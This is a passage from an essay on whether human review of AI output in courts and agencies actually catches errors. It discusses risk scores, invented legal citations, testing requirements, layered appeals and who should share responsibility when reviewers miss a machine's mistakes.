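The mid-Atlantic bail study supports the first objection for risk scores, at least for most judges. The objection is weaker for invented citations, which anyone can catch by looking them up. The evidence for the second objection comes mostly from how courts and agencies justify their tools. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court listed serious doubts about COMPAS and then relied on judges to use it with care. Article 22 of the GDPR is open to the same criticism, since adding a competent human reviewer can take a decision outside its scope. The AI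 Act is less open to it because its accuracy and testing requirements apply however many people review the output.

Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, with the evidence open to public and democratic review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but testing whether judges press it when they should would take planted errors like those described earlier.

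### Duties without error rates

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, makes a similar argument about the duties of lawyers and judges. To decide how carefully to check a tool's output, they need to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams says no body of evidence establishes any of this for legal AI. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

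Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for trusting the tool. A lawyer might use a tool successfully for a year to summarise short contracts, then give it a 500-page trial record. The earlier success is weak evidence that it will handle the new task well, and the vendor may have changed the model since. Williams finds that institutions respond to this lack of evidence with procedures, such as training courses, written policies and sign-off forms. In *Withers v. Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which both sides cited fake authorities, a lawyer at one firm filed invented material despite the firm's written policy requiring independent verification.

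Some official advice tells courts and legal aid groups to run their own tests. One New York judge did so in 2024, after an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation. The judge put the same investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. The differences were a sensible reason for caution, but the test could not show how often Copilot is wrong.

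Williams's strongest point is that the only sure way to find what a machine left out is to read the whole file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A judge who must "carefully review" a summary therefore has to either give up most of the time saved or sign off on something nobody has fully checked.

Williams contrasts this with electronic discovery, in which software sorts a company's documents by whether they are relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers can check a random sample by hand and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted such estimates for over a decade. Williams argues that these methods do not work for drafting, because every generated document is unique. This argument goes too far, since doctors measure how often a treatment fails even though every patient is unique. Researchers have already measured how often legal tools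 give wrong answers and how many planted citation errors software detects. These figures cover few tasks and go out of date quickly, which supports Williams's complaint that the evidence is thin, but they also show that researchers could collect more.

### Other people who can catch the error

Defenders of the current rules can reply that the law has always relied on more than one reviewer. The judge has to give reasons, the losing side can look for mistakes in them and challenge the ruling, and a higher court can reverse it. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors. The judge catches 40, the opposing lawyer catches 30 of the remaining 60, and an appeal catches 9 of the last 30, so 21 survive. These numbers are invented, but they show how several mediocre checks can add up to a fairly good one. Experiments on people who review advice on their own leave out the later checks.

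The recorded failures partly support this reply, since opposing lawyers and appeal judges found many of the errors that trial judges had missed. But the calculation assumes that each check works equally well on whatever the previous one missed. An error that is hard for the judge to see, such as an omitted document, is often hard for everyone else to see too. Someone without a lawyer may lose the second and third checks, which in the example would leave 60 errors instead of 21. And a department can lose appeal after appeal and keep applying the same faulty method to everyone who does not appeal, as happened with Robodebt.

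The other reply is that somebody must answer for the decision, however well people review machine advice. A person facing prison or a debt can demand reasons from a judge or an official and challenge those reasons, but cannot do either with a risk score. A duty to verify also stops a judge from using the software as an excuse. This is a sound argument for keeping a named person responsible, even if doing so does not make that person's review more accurate.

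The named person need not be the only one responsible. A magistrate with five minutes per case did not choose the risk tool, set the timetable or decide what would appear on the screen. The officials who did could have tested whether magistrates notice the tool's mistakes under those conditions. If they did not test this, they should share the blame when a magistrate misses a mistake.
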